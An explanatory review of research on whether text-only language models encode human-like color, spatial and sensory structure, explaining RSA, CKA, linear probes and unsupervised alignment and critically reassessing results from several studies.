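# Color Space, Maps and Other Perceptual Structure in Text-Only Language Models

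## What does it mean to find perceptual structure in a text-only model?

A text-only language model learns words for colors without seeing the colors. It represents each color word as a list of numbers. If we plot these lists as points, they fall into an order that a person with ordinary color vision would recognize, with orange between red and yellow. Researchers have looked for the same kind of order in words for places, sounds and tastes.

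Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) give a simple example in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*. They took color names from a large online survey, put each name into the same short prompt, and passed the prompts to an OpenAI model that accepts text and returns 3,072 numbers for each one. They reduced each list to three numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which a set of points varies most. The points lay roughly along a bent and stretched loop, from red through purple, blue, green, yellow and orange back to red. The researchers had first removed pale and grayish colors and names taken from fruits and gemstones, so the loop is tidier than it would be for the whole color vocabulary.

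The colors in the plot form a closed loop, whereas wavelengths of light run along a line from red to violet. No single wavelength looks purple, and red and blue meet through purple only in human vision. The plot therefore shows the order of colors as people see them, which is why the structure is called perceptual and not simply physical.

### How a color word becomes a point

A text-only language model learns by predicting words from other words, with no images, sound or sensor readings in its training data. Some models predict the next word, and others, such as Google's BERT, fill in hidden words. Software first replaces each word, or piece of a word, with its entry number in a fixed vocabulary. The number for "orange" is no more related to the number for "red" than to the number for "parliament", so any similarity the model learns between "orange" and "red" must come from how people use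 the words.

The model turns each entry number into a vector, a list of numbers that can be treated as the coordinates of a point. Any vector that stands for a word or phrase is an embedding. Older methods such as word2vec, GloVe and fastText compute one static embedding per word, the same in every sentence. A modern model recomputes the vector at each layer based on the surrounding words, and each layer's vector is called an activation. "Orange" therefore has many activations, some of them influenced by the fruit sense of the word, and an experimenter has to choose which to use. Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, dealt with this by placing every color term in the same plain sentences about the same objects and averaging the results.

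Perceptual structure in a text-only model starts from co-occurrence, which is how often two words appear near each other. Raw counts are misleading because common words appear near everything. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this by taking the logarithm of how much more often two words co-occur than chance would predict. Suppose that one word in 1,000 is "red" and one in 10,000 is "orange". If the words occurred independently, one neighboring pair in 10 million would be "red" followed by "orange". If a corpus has eight such pairs in 10 million, the ratio is 8 and the PMI is log 8, about 2.1. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) point out in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* that word2vec and GloVe learn only from pairwise co-occurrence. Large models can also use word order and long passages, but the researchers cite evidence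 that these models learn the pairwise statistics first.

Word co-occurrence could explain why some color structure appears in text-only models. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) suggests that words for close colors, such as "red" and "orange", may co-occur more often than words for distant ones, such as "red" and "green". It also allows that this mapping can be imperfect. For example, "red" and "green" often appear together in text about traffic lights and Christmas decorations. "Grounding" in the title means a connection between a word and what it refers to that runs through perception or action, not only through other words. A text-only model has no such connection of its own.

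### What the points are compared with

To say that a model's arrangement of colors matches human vision, researchers need a map of human color vision. They usually use CIELAB, which the International Commission on Illumination defined in 1976. It gives each color three coordinates: lightness, a position between green and red, and a position between blue and yellow. Its designers wanted equal distances in the space to look like equal differences in color. This is only approximately true, but close enough that researchers use distance in CIELAB to estimate perceived difference. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo, 2026) puts the smallest difference an observer can notice under controlled conditions at about 2.3 units.

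CIELAB is based on experiments in which people matched and compared colors, so it is a product of human judgment. Placing color words in that space requires further judgments. Abdou and colleagues used a study in which 51 speakers of American English named 330 color chips, and they placed each word at the average position of the chips given that name. Latitude and longitude, by contrast, are measured by surveyors and satellites and don't depend on how close people feel two cities are. A match between text and a map is therefore agreement with facts that are independent of human judgment, whereas text and CIELAB were both made by people with color vision.

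### Comparing tables of similarities

A vector of 3,072 numbers and a CIELAB color of three numbers share no axes, so we cannot subtract one from the other. One way around this is to compare the relations among the items instead of the items themselves. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, does this in three steps. Researchers collect a vector for each item in each system, compute a table of the similarity (or distance) between every pair of items within each system, and correlate the two tables. *Representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Kievit, 2013) describes these steps for brain recordings.

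Four color words are enough to do it by hand. They make six pairs, and the similarities below are invented.

| Pair | Similarity for people | Rank | Similarity in the model | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red, orange | 0.90 | 1 | 0.70 | 1 |
| orange, yellow | 0.80 | 2 | 0.61 | 3 |
| red, yellow | 0.50 | 3 | 0.60 | 4 |
| red, blue | 0.30 | 4 | 0.66 | 2 |
| yellow, blue | 0.20 | 5 | 0.58 | 5 |
| orange, blue | 0.10 | 6 | 0.45 | 6 |

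The invented model rates "red" and "blue" as too similar, as a real one might if the two words often appear together in descriptions of flags. The ranks differ by 1, 1 and 2 in three rows and agree in the rest, so the squared differences add up to 6. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 − (6 × 6)/(6 × 35), or 0.83. Kendall's rank correlation, which some studies use instead, is based on pairs of rows. The two columns put 13 of the 15 possible pairs in the same order and 2 in opposite orders, which gives (13 − 2)/15, or 0.73. Because the two measures give different values for the same data, a Kendall figure from one study should not be compared directly with a Spearman figure from another.

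The model's similarities cluster between 0.45 and 0.70, while the human ones spread from 0.10 to 0.90. A rank correlation has an advantage here because this difference in spread does not affect it. Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) note in *Getting aligned on representational alignment* that the same holds for any distortion that preserves the order of the entries.

The usual significance tests do not apply to the value of 0.83, because each word appears in three of the six pairs, so the pairs are not independent. The standard alternative is to shuffle the word labels in one table and recompute the value. Four words allow 24 labelings, and here only the true one reaches 0.83 (the next best gives 0.60). The chance of a random labeling reaching 0.83 is therefore 1 in 24, which is the lowest chance possible with four words.

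Centered kernel alignment (CKA) is closely related to RSA. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) introduced it for comparing neural networks. One builds the two similarity tables as before, subtracts the row and column averages from each, multiplies matching cells, adds up the products, and divides by the overall sizes of the two tables. The result, which runs from 0 to 1, is the cosine of the angle between the tables when each is treated as one long vector. Rotating a space or enlarging it evenly leaves the score unchanged. Unlike the rank version of RSA, CKA depends on how large the similarities are as well as on their order. A score is hard to interpret on its own, because it changes with the number of items and with a setting that controls how quickly similarity falls off with distance. Loyola and colleagues, who use CKA to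 compare models with CIELAB, therefore use their scores to compare layers, not to measure how much perceptual structure a model has.

### Reading a property out with a probe

The other way to deal with the missing axes is to fit a linear probe, which is a linear regression that predicts some property, such as a city's latitude, from a model's vectors. The probe multiplies each number in a vector by a weight, then adds the products and a constant to get its prediction. The experimenter fits the weights on some cities and tests them on others.

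The usual score is R², the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions explain. It equals 1 minus the sum of squared errors divided by the sum of the true values' squared deviations from their mean. For example, three test cities at latitudes 10, 40 and 70 have a mean latitude of 40, and their squared deviations add up to 1,800. A probe that misses each city by 15 degrees has squared errors totaling 675 and an R² of 0.63. If it misses each by 30 degrees, the squared errors total 2,700 and R² is −0.5, which is worse than predicting 40 for every city.

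Testing on held-out items is essential because, with 20 color words and vectors of a thousand numbers or more, there are almost always weights that reproduce the training colors exactly, whatever the vectors contain. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) gives this as a reason for not fitting a regression to CIELAB at all. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) observed that a flexible enough probe with enough data can also learn any task by memorization, from vectors that merely keep the words distinct, so a high score may reflect what the probe learned rather than what the model learned. They proposed a control task, in which each word gets a random answer and the same probe is trained on those answers. The score on the real task minus the score on the control task is called selectivity, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026),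 a review of interpretability research, still presents it as the baseline for probes. Abdou and colleagues adapted the control task to color by randomly swapping the chips' CIELAB codes ten times.

Shuffled controls can miss overlap between training and test items, however. In the probe experiments of Abdou and colleagues, each chip's vector was a weighted average of the embeddings of the names that speakers gave it. Two neighboring chips that everybody calls "green" therefore have the same vector, so a probe trained on one has already been trained on the other's input. Shuffling removes this advantage along with any real structure, so the control score stays low and selectivity looks good. To test generalization, a held-out item needs a vector that did not appear in training.

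### Why the measures disagree

A probe can recover hue perfectly even when RSA detects no hue structure. Suppose a model represents each color word with two numbers. The first is the word's position in hue, which is 0 for "red", 1 for "orange", 2 for "yellow" and 4 for "blue". The second is 10 for "orange", which also names a fruit, and 0 for the others. A probe that gives the first number a weight of one and the second a weight of zero recovers hue with an R² of 1. But the distance between "red" and "orange" is just over 10, while the distance between "red" and "blue" is 4. The RSA score, computed as the rank correlation between the model's six pairwise distances and the six differences in hue, is about −0.1.

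Vectors in real models have thousands of directions, most of which presumably have nothing to do with color. Kornblith and colleagues explain that distances depend mainly on the directions along which the points spread most, whereas a measure that permits any linear transformation ignores how much the points spread along each direction. A high probe score means that color information is present and easy to extract. A high RSA score is a stronger result because it means that color accounts for a good part of how the untransformed vectors are arranged.

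RSA can also mislead, because a high score may reflect only agreement between broad categories. For example, two systems might each contain the same nine colors: three reds, three greens and three blues. In both systems, shades of one family lie about 1 unit apart, while reds are 10 units from greens, greens 12 from blues and reds 14 from blues. Within each family, the small distances in one system are unrelated to those in the other. Of the 36 pairs, 27 combine colors from different families, and their large distances dominate the result, so an ordinary correlation is close to 1. Yet nobody could tell from the distance tables which point in the red family is scarlet and which is crimson.

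In *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, Kawakita, Oizumi and colleagues (2023) raise this objection to studies that report only correlations. RSA assumes that red in one table corresponds to red in the other. In unsupervised alignment, an algorithm receives the two tables without labels and searches for the pairing that best matches the distances between items in one table to the distances between their partners in the other. The search can get stuck on a poor pairing, so they ran it 500 times and kept the best fit. Only then did they use the labels to count how many colors were matched to themselves. With 93 colors, guessing gets about 1 percent right.

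This test is demanding, and it can fail even when the two structures match. If colors sat at equal steps around a perfect circle, rotating the circle by one step would leave every distance unchanged, and the algorithm could not identify which point was red. It needs the irregularities of color space, so success is impressive because it requires the fine detail to be present. Kawakita and colleagues add that a correlation means little without a baseline, such as the correlation between a simple color formula and the same human judgments.

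### What a match could mean

Karkada and colleagues treat hue and geographic location as continuous variables behind word statistics, so that how often two color words or two place names co-occur depends on how far apart they sit on the color wheel or the map. On this reading, a good match between a text-only model and perception arises because hue and location are latents, unobserved variables that account for patterns in what we observe, and both perception and language carry information about them. Stated precisely, this would require that one can recover the latent from either source alone and that the two sources are nearly independent once the latent is known.

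The other, more deflationary reading is that sighted people described what they saw, and the model has recovered their description from the text. Its color space would then be a human color space learned secondhand, much as a careful reader of travel books may learn the layout of a city without having been there.

Color and location affect this choice differently. The distance between two cities affects trade, travel and news, so it could be reflected in text even when no writer meant to describe it. Distances in CIELAB are defined only relative to human observers, so it is harder to see how they could get into text except through people with color vision.

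Both readings assume there is a match worth explaining, so the first question is how strong that match is. If a model had learned only that red, orange and yellow go together and that blue and green are separate from them, a few stock phrases about warm and cool colors would account for it, leaving little for either reading to explain.

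## How closely does the arrangement of color words match human color space?

The loop of color names that Modell and colleagues plotted has the hues in the right order. Because such a loop can still bunch some colors together and spread others apart, they also checked the spacing. They linked each point to its nearest neighbors, measured the shortest route through these links between every two points, and compared it with the distance between the two hues on a color wheel. They judged a match in spacing only weakly plausible for colors, whereas the same test on the days of the year gave a correlation of 0.97.

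A color wheel leaves out lightness and saturation, so other studies compare the arrangement of color words with CIELAB. They find a loose match that is better than chance. Some scores are much higher than others, but these depend heavily on information about how people named the colors, which the experimenters built into the test.

### A test on 18 color words

Later work on this question starts from the study by Abdou and colleagues. In their naming data, 51 speakers could use any single word to name each of 330 color chips. They used 122 words, including "seafoam", "dew" and "puke". For their comparisons, the researchers kept the 18 most common, which were the basic color terms, such as "red" and "blue", and a few others, such as "turquoise" and "maroon".

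They took vectors for these words from three text-only models, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA. BERT and RoBERTa learn by filling in hidden words, and ELECTRA learns by identifying which words have been replaced. They gave each model the color words in three ways: alone, in sentences drawn at random from a large collection of web pages, and in controlled sentences. The controlled sentences combined three frames with 122 objects that come in many colors, such as skirts and fans, giving 366 sentences per color word. The two simpler baselines were fastText and a list of each color word's PMI values with every other word in the vocabulary, based on co-occurrence within one, two or three words.

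For RSA, the researchers turned each CIELAB distance into a similarity with the formula exp(−0.001 × distance²). Colors 10 units apart then have a similarity of 0.90, colors 30 apart 0.41, and colors 60 apart 0.03. The formula reflects an assumption from psychology that once two colors are far enough apart to look different, extra distance changes nothing. Using this formula could not have affected the result, because the researchers compared the tables with Kendall's rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the pairs, and the formula preserves that order.

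They also fitted a linear probe to predict a chip's three CIELAB coordinates from the weighted average of its names' vectors. They fitted it on five-sixths of the chips and tested it on the rest, rotating the groups so that every chip was tested once. They scored the probe by selectivity, with shuffled CIELAB codes as the control task.

| Word vectors | RSA, best layer | RSA, average of layers | Linear map, best layer | Linear map, average of layers |
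|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, word alone | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| RoBERTa, word alone | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| ELECTRA, word alone | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| BERT, controlled sentences | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| RoBERTa, controlled sentences | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| ELECTRA, controlled sentences | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| fastText | 0.23 | one vector only | 0.72 | one vector only |
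| PMI lists | 0.11 to 0.17 | one vector only | 0.70 to 0.72 | one vector only |

The random web sentences gave much the same picture as the controlled ones, with best layers between 0.20 and 0.26 on RSA.

The Kendall correlation between BERT's best layer and CIELAB is 0.24, which is low. Given two pairs of colors, the two match on which pair is more alike about 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The agreement is still unlikely to be luck, since most layers of the models showed a significant correlation, and no significant correlation remained in any set-up when the researchers shuffled the colors' positions in CIELAB.

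Best-layer scores favor the large models, because each has about two dozen layers to choose from while fastText has one vector per word. RoBERTa's best-layer score of 0.33 is the highest RSA score in the study, but it comes from words shown alone, where the average over layers is 0.02. In controlled sentences, BERT averages 0.19, below fastText's 0.23. Abdou and colleagues' conclusion that pretrained models such as BERT capture the arrangement markedly better than simple models holds against the raw PMI lists. On RSA, it does not hold against fastText, which has no access to sentence context.

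The researchers found some of the highest correlations for "violet", "orange" and "purple". In both BERT and CIELAB, the words nearest to "violet" included "purple", "lavender", "pink" and "orange", and the farthest included "aqua", "olive", "black" and "gray". The order of words within such clusters did not match consistently, so the agreement is mostly between broad groups. Part of it also has a botanical explanation, since violets, lavender, pinks and oranges are all plants. The controlled sentences about skirts and fans should weaken that association but may not remove it.

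### Would random vectors do as well?

The linear map scores three times as high as RSA, but this does not by itself show that the models represent much more about color than the similarity tables show, because each chip's vector mixes the word vectors in proportions that come from people who were looking at the chip. If 30 speakers called a chip "green" and 21 called it "blue", its vector is 30/51 of the "green" vector plus 21/51 of the "blue" one, and we can tell from those proportions alone that the chip is a bluish green.

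A probe can extract those proportions from almost any word vectors. Let v(w) be the vector of word w and p(w) the share of speakers who used w for a given chip. The chip's vector is the sum of p(w)v(w) over the 18 words. For any 18 target numbers a(w), one per word, the probe's prediction for the chip is the sum of p(w)a(w) if its weights u satisfy u·v(w) = a(w) for every word. Vectors in these models have 1,024 numbers, so finding u means solving 18 equations with 1,024 unknowns. A solution exists unless some word's vector is an exact linear combination of the others.

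Suppose the targets are typical positions on the blue-yellow axis, say +20 for "green" and −30 for "blue" (invented figures). The chip with 30 votes for "green" and 21 for "blue" gets a prediction of (30 × 20 − 21 × 30)/51, or −0.6, about midway between the two. This calculation doesn't depend on how similar the vectors for "green" and "blue" are. Without a penalty on large weights, the best-fitting probe would make the same predictions whether each word's vector came from BERT, fastText or 1,024 random numbers, provided that the training chips between them use all 18 words in varied enough proportions.

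In *A Compressed Sensing View of Unsupervised Text Embeddings, Bag-of-n-Grams, and LSTMs*, Arora, Khodak and colleagues (2018) proved a related result for whole documents. They gave every word a random vector and represented a document by adding up the vectors of its words. If the vectors are long enough, a linear classifier that uses only these sums does nearly as well as one that uses the word counts. The result is approximate for a vocabulary of thousands of words, but exact for 18 color words and vectors of 1,024 numbers.

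The proportions are also good data about color. *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* compared the same 51 speakers' names with names its authors collected online. On an index where chance agreement scores about 0 and identical groupings score 1, the two sets scored 0.75 when people named colors freely and 0.73 when they chose from a short list. A probe that recovers such stable naming habits will locate most chips fairly well.

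The results fit this explanation. When the models saw color words alone, the similarity tables barely matched CIELAB on average, yet the linear map still averaged 0.73, 0.73 and 0.64. Every best-layer and baseline score in the study lies between 0.70 and 0.78, whether the vectors come from a large network or from a count of neighboring words. The remaining differences could still reflect some color structure, because the researchers penalized large weights, which favors vectors that make the needed distinctions easy to draw. But a difference between 0.76 and 0.72 is a much smaller finding than a score of 0.76.

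The shuffled control cannot detect this problem, because it breaks the link between the naming proportions and the colors. The experiment needs the opposite control, which keeps the colors and the proportions but replaces the word vectors with random ones. Abdou and colleagues do not report this control in the main text or the appendices, although the technique was known at the time. *Examining the rhetorical capacities of neural language models* (2020) describes giving each word a fixed random vector and rerunning the probe on it. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) notes that probes do surprisingly well even on networks with random, untrained weights. Another remedy would be to hold out whole words, fitting the probe on 17 color words and testing it on the eighteenth, since random vectors would carry no information about where the held-out word belongs.

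RSA avoids this problem because it compares the words' own vectors without mixing them. The naming data are used only to set each word's position in CIELAB. The dissimilarities between random vectors would vary only by chance, so their expected correlation with CIELAB distances is zero. The RSA scores of about 0.2 are therefore the study's real evidence that text alone carries the arrangement of colors.

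The researchers found that the linear map could explain about 70 percent of the variance in the chips' colors using 30 to 40 of a vector's numbers. Random vectors would also allow a compact solution, because 18 numbers are normally enough to tell 18 words apart, so the finding does not by itself show that a compact region of the model is devoted to color.

They also found that warm colors match CIELAB better on average than cool ones. They relate this to research showing that people communicate warm colors more efficiently, in that a listener can more easily work out from the name which chip the speaker means. In the linear map, the chips with the worst predictions included those that most speakers called "green" or "blue". Igali and Shamoi (2026) note in *Beyond Color Geometry* that a broad category such as green can take up much more of color space than a narrow one such as yellow. Because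 the chips that everybody calls "green" share one vector, the probe must predict the same color for all of them and will miss the outlying greens by a wide margin. A listener who hears only "green" likewise can't tell which of these chips the speaker means. The link between prediction and communication may thus come from the naming data alone. In RSA, "violet" and "purple" were also among the best-matched words, though few people would call them warm.

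The study's comparison with corpus statistics is more informative about text. Color words that tend to appear in fixed combinations matched CIELAB less well, which makes sense because a phrase such as "red tape" gives no information about the color red. Words that occur in a wider variety of grammatical roles, or that more often modify a noun directly, as in "a red skirt", matched better. These correlations are only suggestive because there were so few color words.

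### Stranger names for colors

Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2023), in *Perceptual Structure in the Absence of Grounding for LLMs*, tried a much harder case than single common words. They collected 953,522 colors with English names of up to five words from ColorNames, a website where anyone can name a color. They scored the names for concreteness from 1 to 5, with "red pine brown" getting 4.3 and "mysterious skyscape" 1.9. They also used a program to rate each name's subjectivity from 0 to 1, and "mathematically perfect purple" scored 1.

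They then compared the names' vectors from BERT, RoBERTa and another language model, T5, with the colors. The match was poor overall and got worse as the names became more subjective. Linear maps and RSA showed much the same pattern. FastText was again hard to beat. The researchers suggest that it handles unusual names well because it builds vectors from fragments of words.

With BERT, the linear map scored 0.401 on names that contained a color word and 0.381 on names that did not. Loyola and colleagues attribute the drop from the earlier study's high scores to the abstract and subjective language. That is surely part of the reason, but they also changed the test. They gave each color the vector of one name, whereas the earlier study mixed names in proportions set by 51 viewers, so the naming weights could no longer raise the score. The scores are also not measured in quite the same way,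 and nobody has separated the two causes. The study has no human baseline either. A person who reads "mysterious skyscape" cannot tell exactly which color its inventor had in mind, so a model should not be expected to.

In a second experiment, the researchers left the colors out and asked the models to compare names. Each prompt gave several completed examples, then a sentence relating two color names with a gap for a comparative such as "darker" or "lighter". The models often ranked the correct word first among 81 possible comparatives, and subjectivity made little difference. The mean reciprocal rank for a sample of yellows was 0.68 (it would be 1 if the correct word always came first and 0.5 if it always came second). Loyola and colleagues infer that models retain some color structure that they cannot translate into color coordinates. The evidence would be stronger if the scores were compared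 with a simple baseline, because a model that always ranked the most frequent comparative first might also score well.

### Layer by layer in newer models

In 2026 Loyola and colleagues returned to the question using models that predict the next word, as chatbots do. Five were trained only on text: two sizes of Google's Gemma 2, Meta's Llama 3.1, Mistral 7B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They have between 2 and 9 billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading models. The study also included a version of Gemma trained on images, but the figures below exclude it.

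The main data were 8,521 color descriptions in ten languages, 4,677 of them in English. Most were plain, such as "dark green". The researchers averaged the vectors of all the pieces of a description at each layer and compared the result with CIELAB using CKA. The match was closest between layers 0 and 6 and was about 80 percent lower at the last layer. Because CKA scores change with the number of items, they repeated the test on five random sets of 122 English descriptions, the size of their smaller set of Munsell color chips. They also compared English descriptions with and without a basic color term.

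| Model | Peak, 122 descriptions | Last layer, 122 descriptions | Layer of peak | Peak with a basic color term | Peak without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.26 | 0.09 | 1 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.25 | 0.17 | 4.4 on average | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.07 |

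Loyola and colleagues describe a "perceptual window" in the early to intermediate layers, but in three of the five models the peak is at layer 0, before the network has done any processing. A description's vector at that layer is an average of static embeddings, much like one from fastText. This study and that of Abdou and colleagues therefore both suggest that whatever color arrangement a language model has is available from its simplest word-level statistics, and that reading words in context adds little to it.

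The researchers argue that the match declines afterward because the later layers prepare the prediction of the next word, for which perceived similarity is of little use. They also found that the decline was accompanied by a fall in effective rank, a measure of how evenly a set of vectors spreads over its available directions. The correlation between the two was above 0.75 in every model and data set. This suggests that the later layers may still contain the color information. When a few directions come to dominate the vectors, they also dominate the similarities that CKA compares, so the match could decline even if color remained intact in the other directions.

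The decline also occurs in models trained on images. Igali and Shamoi gave eleven image models patches and shaded spheres in the 330 chip colors, then compared the models' color similarities with overlapping color categories from a survey of 2,496 people. In the models that learn to match images with captions, agreement began high and fell steadily with depth. Only two models, which learn to reconstruct hidden parts of an image, kept it through the final layer. Igali and Shamoi think this may be because reconstruction requires exact color, though the models differ in other ways as well. A network that receives color directly can apparently still lose the human arrangement if its task does not require it, so a decline in the later layers is weak evidence that a text model lacks grounding.

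Linear probes can test whether color information survives. Loyola and colleagues trained them on six tasks, such as telling warm colors from cool ones. On that task, accuracy reached 96.7 percent for Mistral at layer 6, 95.0 percent for Llama at layer 4 and 90.8 percent for Qwen at layer 2, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Accuracy was lower in the final layers, which suggests that some color information fades or becomes harder to extract.

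The researchers further claim that a layer's match with CIELAB predicts how well it does on color tasks. The evidence for this is thin. They highlight a correlation of 0.70 for Llama, but it is one of 120 they computed. Only 15 of those (12.5 percent) were significant, and chance alone would produce about 6. The average strength was 0.38. They also state that accuracy is highest exactly where the match with CIELAB peaks, but in their own tests with smaller samples, the match for Mistral, Llama and Qwen peaks at layer 0, before the probe's best layer in each case.

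### What basic color terms contribute

The last two columns of the table show the largest effect in the study. Descriptions with a basic color term, such as "bright red", match CIELAB about four times as well as descriptions without one, such as "dull teal". The figures for the smaller Gemma model come from only 27 descriptions of each kind, but the other models had 2,916 and 1,761. Loyola and colleagues conclude that perceptual structure appears mainly when language explicitly names a standard color category.

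Shared words could be a simpler explanation for much of this difference. If each word had a random vector and each description were the average of its words' vectors, "dark green" and "light green" would have a cosine similarity of about 0.5, while "dark green" and "bright red" would have a similarity near 0. People use "green" for colors that look alike, so the similarities would match CIELAB to some extent even though the vectors contained nothing about color. As in the naming-weights problem, perception enters through people's choice of words for each color. The researchers report that random representations score near zero, but not what happens when each word keeps the same random vector across descriptions. That control would show how much of the peak at layer 0 comes from shared words.

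Descriptions such as "dull teal" and "shark skin" share fewer words, so their scores of 0.07 to 0.10 are harder to explain by word overlap. But these descriptions are also vaguer about color, so their scores probably understate what the models have learned from the most common color words.

This result seems to conflict with the same group's earlier one, in which the presence of a color word raised the linear map's score only from 0.381 to 0.401. But a linear probe can learn that "banana" and "sun" indicate yellow and ignore everything else about them, whereas in a CKA comparison a description that mentions a banana will lie close to other fruit. A basic color term therefore helps most when the vectors are compared without training a probe. The two sets of names also came from different sources, and the ColorNames entries are more fanciful.

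### Is the arrangement shared across languages but not perceptual?

Loyola and colleagues took colors with descriptions in two languages, made a similarity table for each language, and compared the tables. In the text-only models, average agreement ranged from 0.60 to 0.71 at layer 0 and from 0.29 to 0.56 at the last layer. The decline was not always steady. In the larger Gemma model, agreement fell from 0.62 to 0.13 halfway through the layers, then rose to 0.47. Since these values are well above the match with CIELAB, the researchers conclude that the models have learned a color geometry that is partly universal across languages but only weakly perceptual, reflecting how languages name colors rather than how colors look.

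The match with CIELAB does seem weak for these models, which agrees with the RSA results on 18 words. The contrast with the higher agreement across languages is less certain, because CKA tends to give higher scores on smaller samples. Llama's last layer scored 0.07 on a sample of up to 1,000 English descriptions and 0.14 on samples of 122. Most of the ten languages have only 164 to 424 descriptions each, and any two of them must share even fewer colors, so part of the higher agreement may come from the smaller samples.

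Color descriptions sort colors into groups, such as all those whose descriptions contain "green", while CIELAB records gradual differences within and between the groups. The English and French similarity tables are both based on such groups, so they can resemble each other more than either resembles CIELAB, even if both languages draw their categories from color vision. If English and French speakers group colors in similar ways, the shared-word effect would make their tables agree even if the word vectors were random. The agreement is therefore evidence that the models have a geometry common to all languages only if it exceeds what the speakers' choice of words produces by itself.

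## What happens when colors, sounds and tastes are given to models as codes?

Some researchers give the model a code for an exact shade instead of a color word, usually the hex code that web pages use, such as #FFA500 for orange. For sounds, they can use a frequency in hertz or a level in decibels. They then ask the model to rate how similar two stimuli are and compare its ratings with those of people who saw or heard them.

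The ratings match people's judgments much better than the vectors of color words match CIELAB. But when the codes contain numbers, part of the task is arithmetic, and GPT-4, which has the best results for color, was trained on images as well as text.

### Ratings for six kinds of stimulus

*Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* tested OpenAI's GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each prompt explained the task, showed three pairs of stimuli with ratings based on human data, and ended with a new pair and a blank for its rating. The researchers averaged each model's ten ratings per pair and computed the Pearson correlation with the human data. The table gives the result for the best of the three models on each kind of stimulus.

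| Stimulus | What the model received | Number of stimuli | Best correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | frequency in hertz | 25 | 0.92 (GPT-4) |
| Loudness | level in decibels | 8 | 0.89 (GPT-3.5) |
| Color | hex code | 14 | 0.84 (GPT-4) |
| Consonants | the written consonant | 16 | 0.57 (GPT-4) |
| Taste | name of the flavor | 10 | 0.54 (GPT-3.5) |
| Timbre | name of the instrument | 12 | 0.42 (GPT-3.5) |

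The figure for color was 0.89 in the 2023 preprint. The 0.57 for consonants is a stronger result than it seems, because two halves of the human raters correlated at only 0.63 with each other on consonants, compared with 0.95 on pitch. The human data for consonants and pitch were new, so the models could not have seen them in training. The other four datasets came from earlier publications.

People hear two tones an octave apart, one with twice the frequency of the other, as more alike than their distance in pitch would suggest. The models' ratings show the same effect, with average similarity falling as the interval grows, then jumping at 12 semitones (one octave). A three-dimensional map made from GPT-3's ratings placed the tones in a spiral with one turn per octave. Some of the spiral's regularity comes from averaging the ratings of all pairs separated by the same interval before making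 the map.

The models also received hex codes for 330 color chips and chose the best of 15 color names for each. Agreement with English speakers was 0.59 for GPT-4, 0.50 for GPT-3.5 and 0.39 for GPT-3. On the same index, agreement between two groups of English speakers was about 0.75. GPT-4 overused "turquoise", which was its most frequent answer for 46 chips, compared with 15 for people.

Russian has separate everyday words for darker blue (*siniy*) and lighter blue (*goluboy*). When prompted in Russian, GPT-4 mostly answered *siniy* for 18 chips and *goluboy* for 33, compared with 29 and 26 for 51 Russian speakers. GPT-3.5 made a similar distinction. The hex codes were the same in both languages, so the extra boundary must come from what the models had learned about Russian words.

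### Matching 93 colors without labels

Kawakita and colleagues used more colors and the stricter test of unsupervised alignment, which matches colors without using their labels. Their human data came from 426 people with typical color vision and 257 with red-green color blindness, who rated pairs of colors from 0 (very similar) to 7 (very different). GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rated the same pairs, given as hex codes, with no example human ratings in the prompt.

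The researchers also computed two baselines directly from the colors. One was the distance between the red, green and blue (RGB) values of the two colors in each pair. The other was CIEDE2000, a formula for color difference based on CIELAB. The table compares each set of ratings or distances with the ratings of people who have typical color vision.

| Source of the similarity table | Spearman correlation | Colors matched to themselves, out of 93 |
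|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 85 (91.4%) |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11 (11.8%) |
| CIELAB formula | 0.71 | 4 (4.3%) |
| RGB distance | 0.60 | 5 (5.4%) |
| People with red-green color blindness | 0.57 | 7 (7.5%) |
| Guessing | 0 | 1 (1.1%) |

GPT-4 and the CIELAB formula have similar correlations, but GPT-4 matches 85 colors and the formula matches only 4. GPT-3.5 does better than its 11 matches suggest, because many of its errors pair a color with a similar one. By this measure, GPT-4's ratings are also much closer than color-blind people's ratings to those of people with typical color vision.

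### How much can a model compute from the digits?

The six characters of a hex code are three two-digit numbers in base 16, which give the amounts of red, green and blue on a scale from 0 to 255. The letters A to F stand for 10 to 15. In #A020F0, a purple, red is 10 × 16 + 0 = 160, green is 2 × 16 + 0 = 32, and blue is 15 × 16 + 0 = 240. Pure red is #FF0000, or 255, 0 and 0. It differs from the purple by 95, 32 and 240, so the distance between them is √(95² + 32² + 240²), or about 260. Orange, #FFA500, differs from red only in its amount of green, so the distance between them is 165. A model that can do this calculation will rate red as closer to orange than to purple, even if it has learned nothing about how any of them look.

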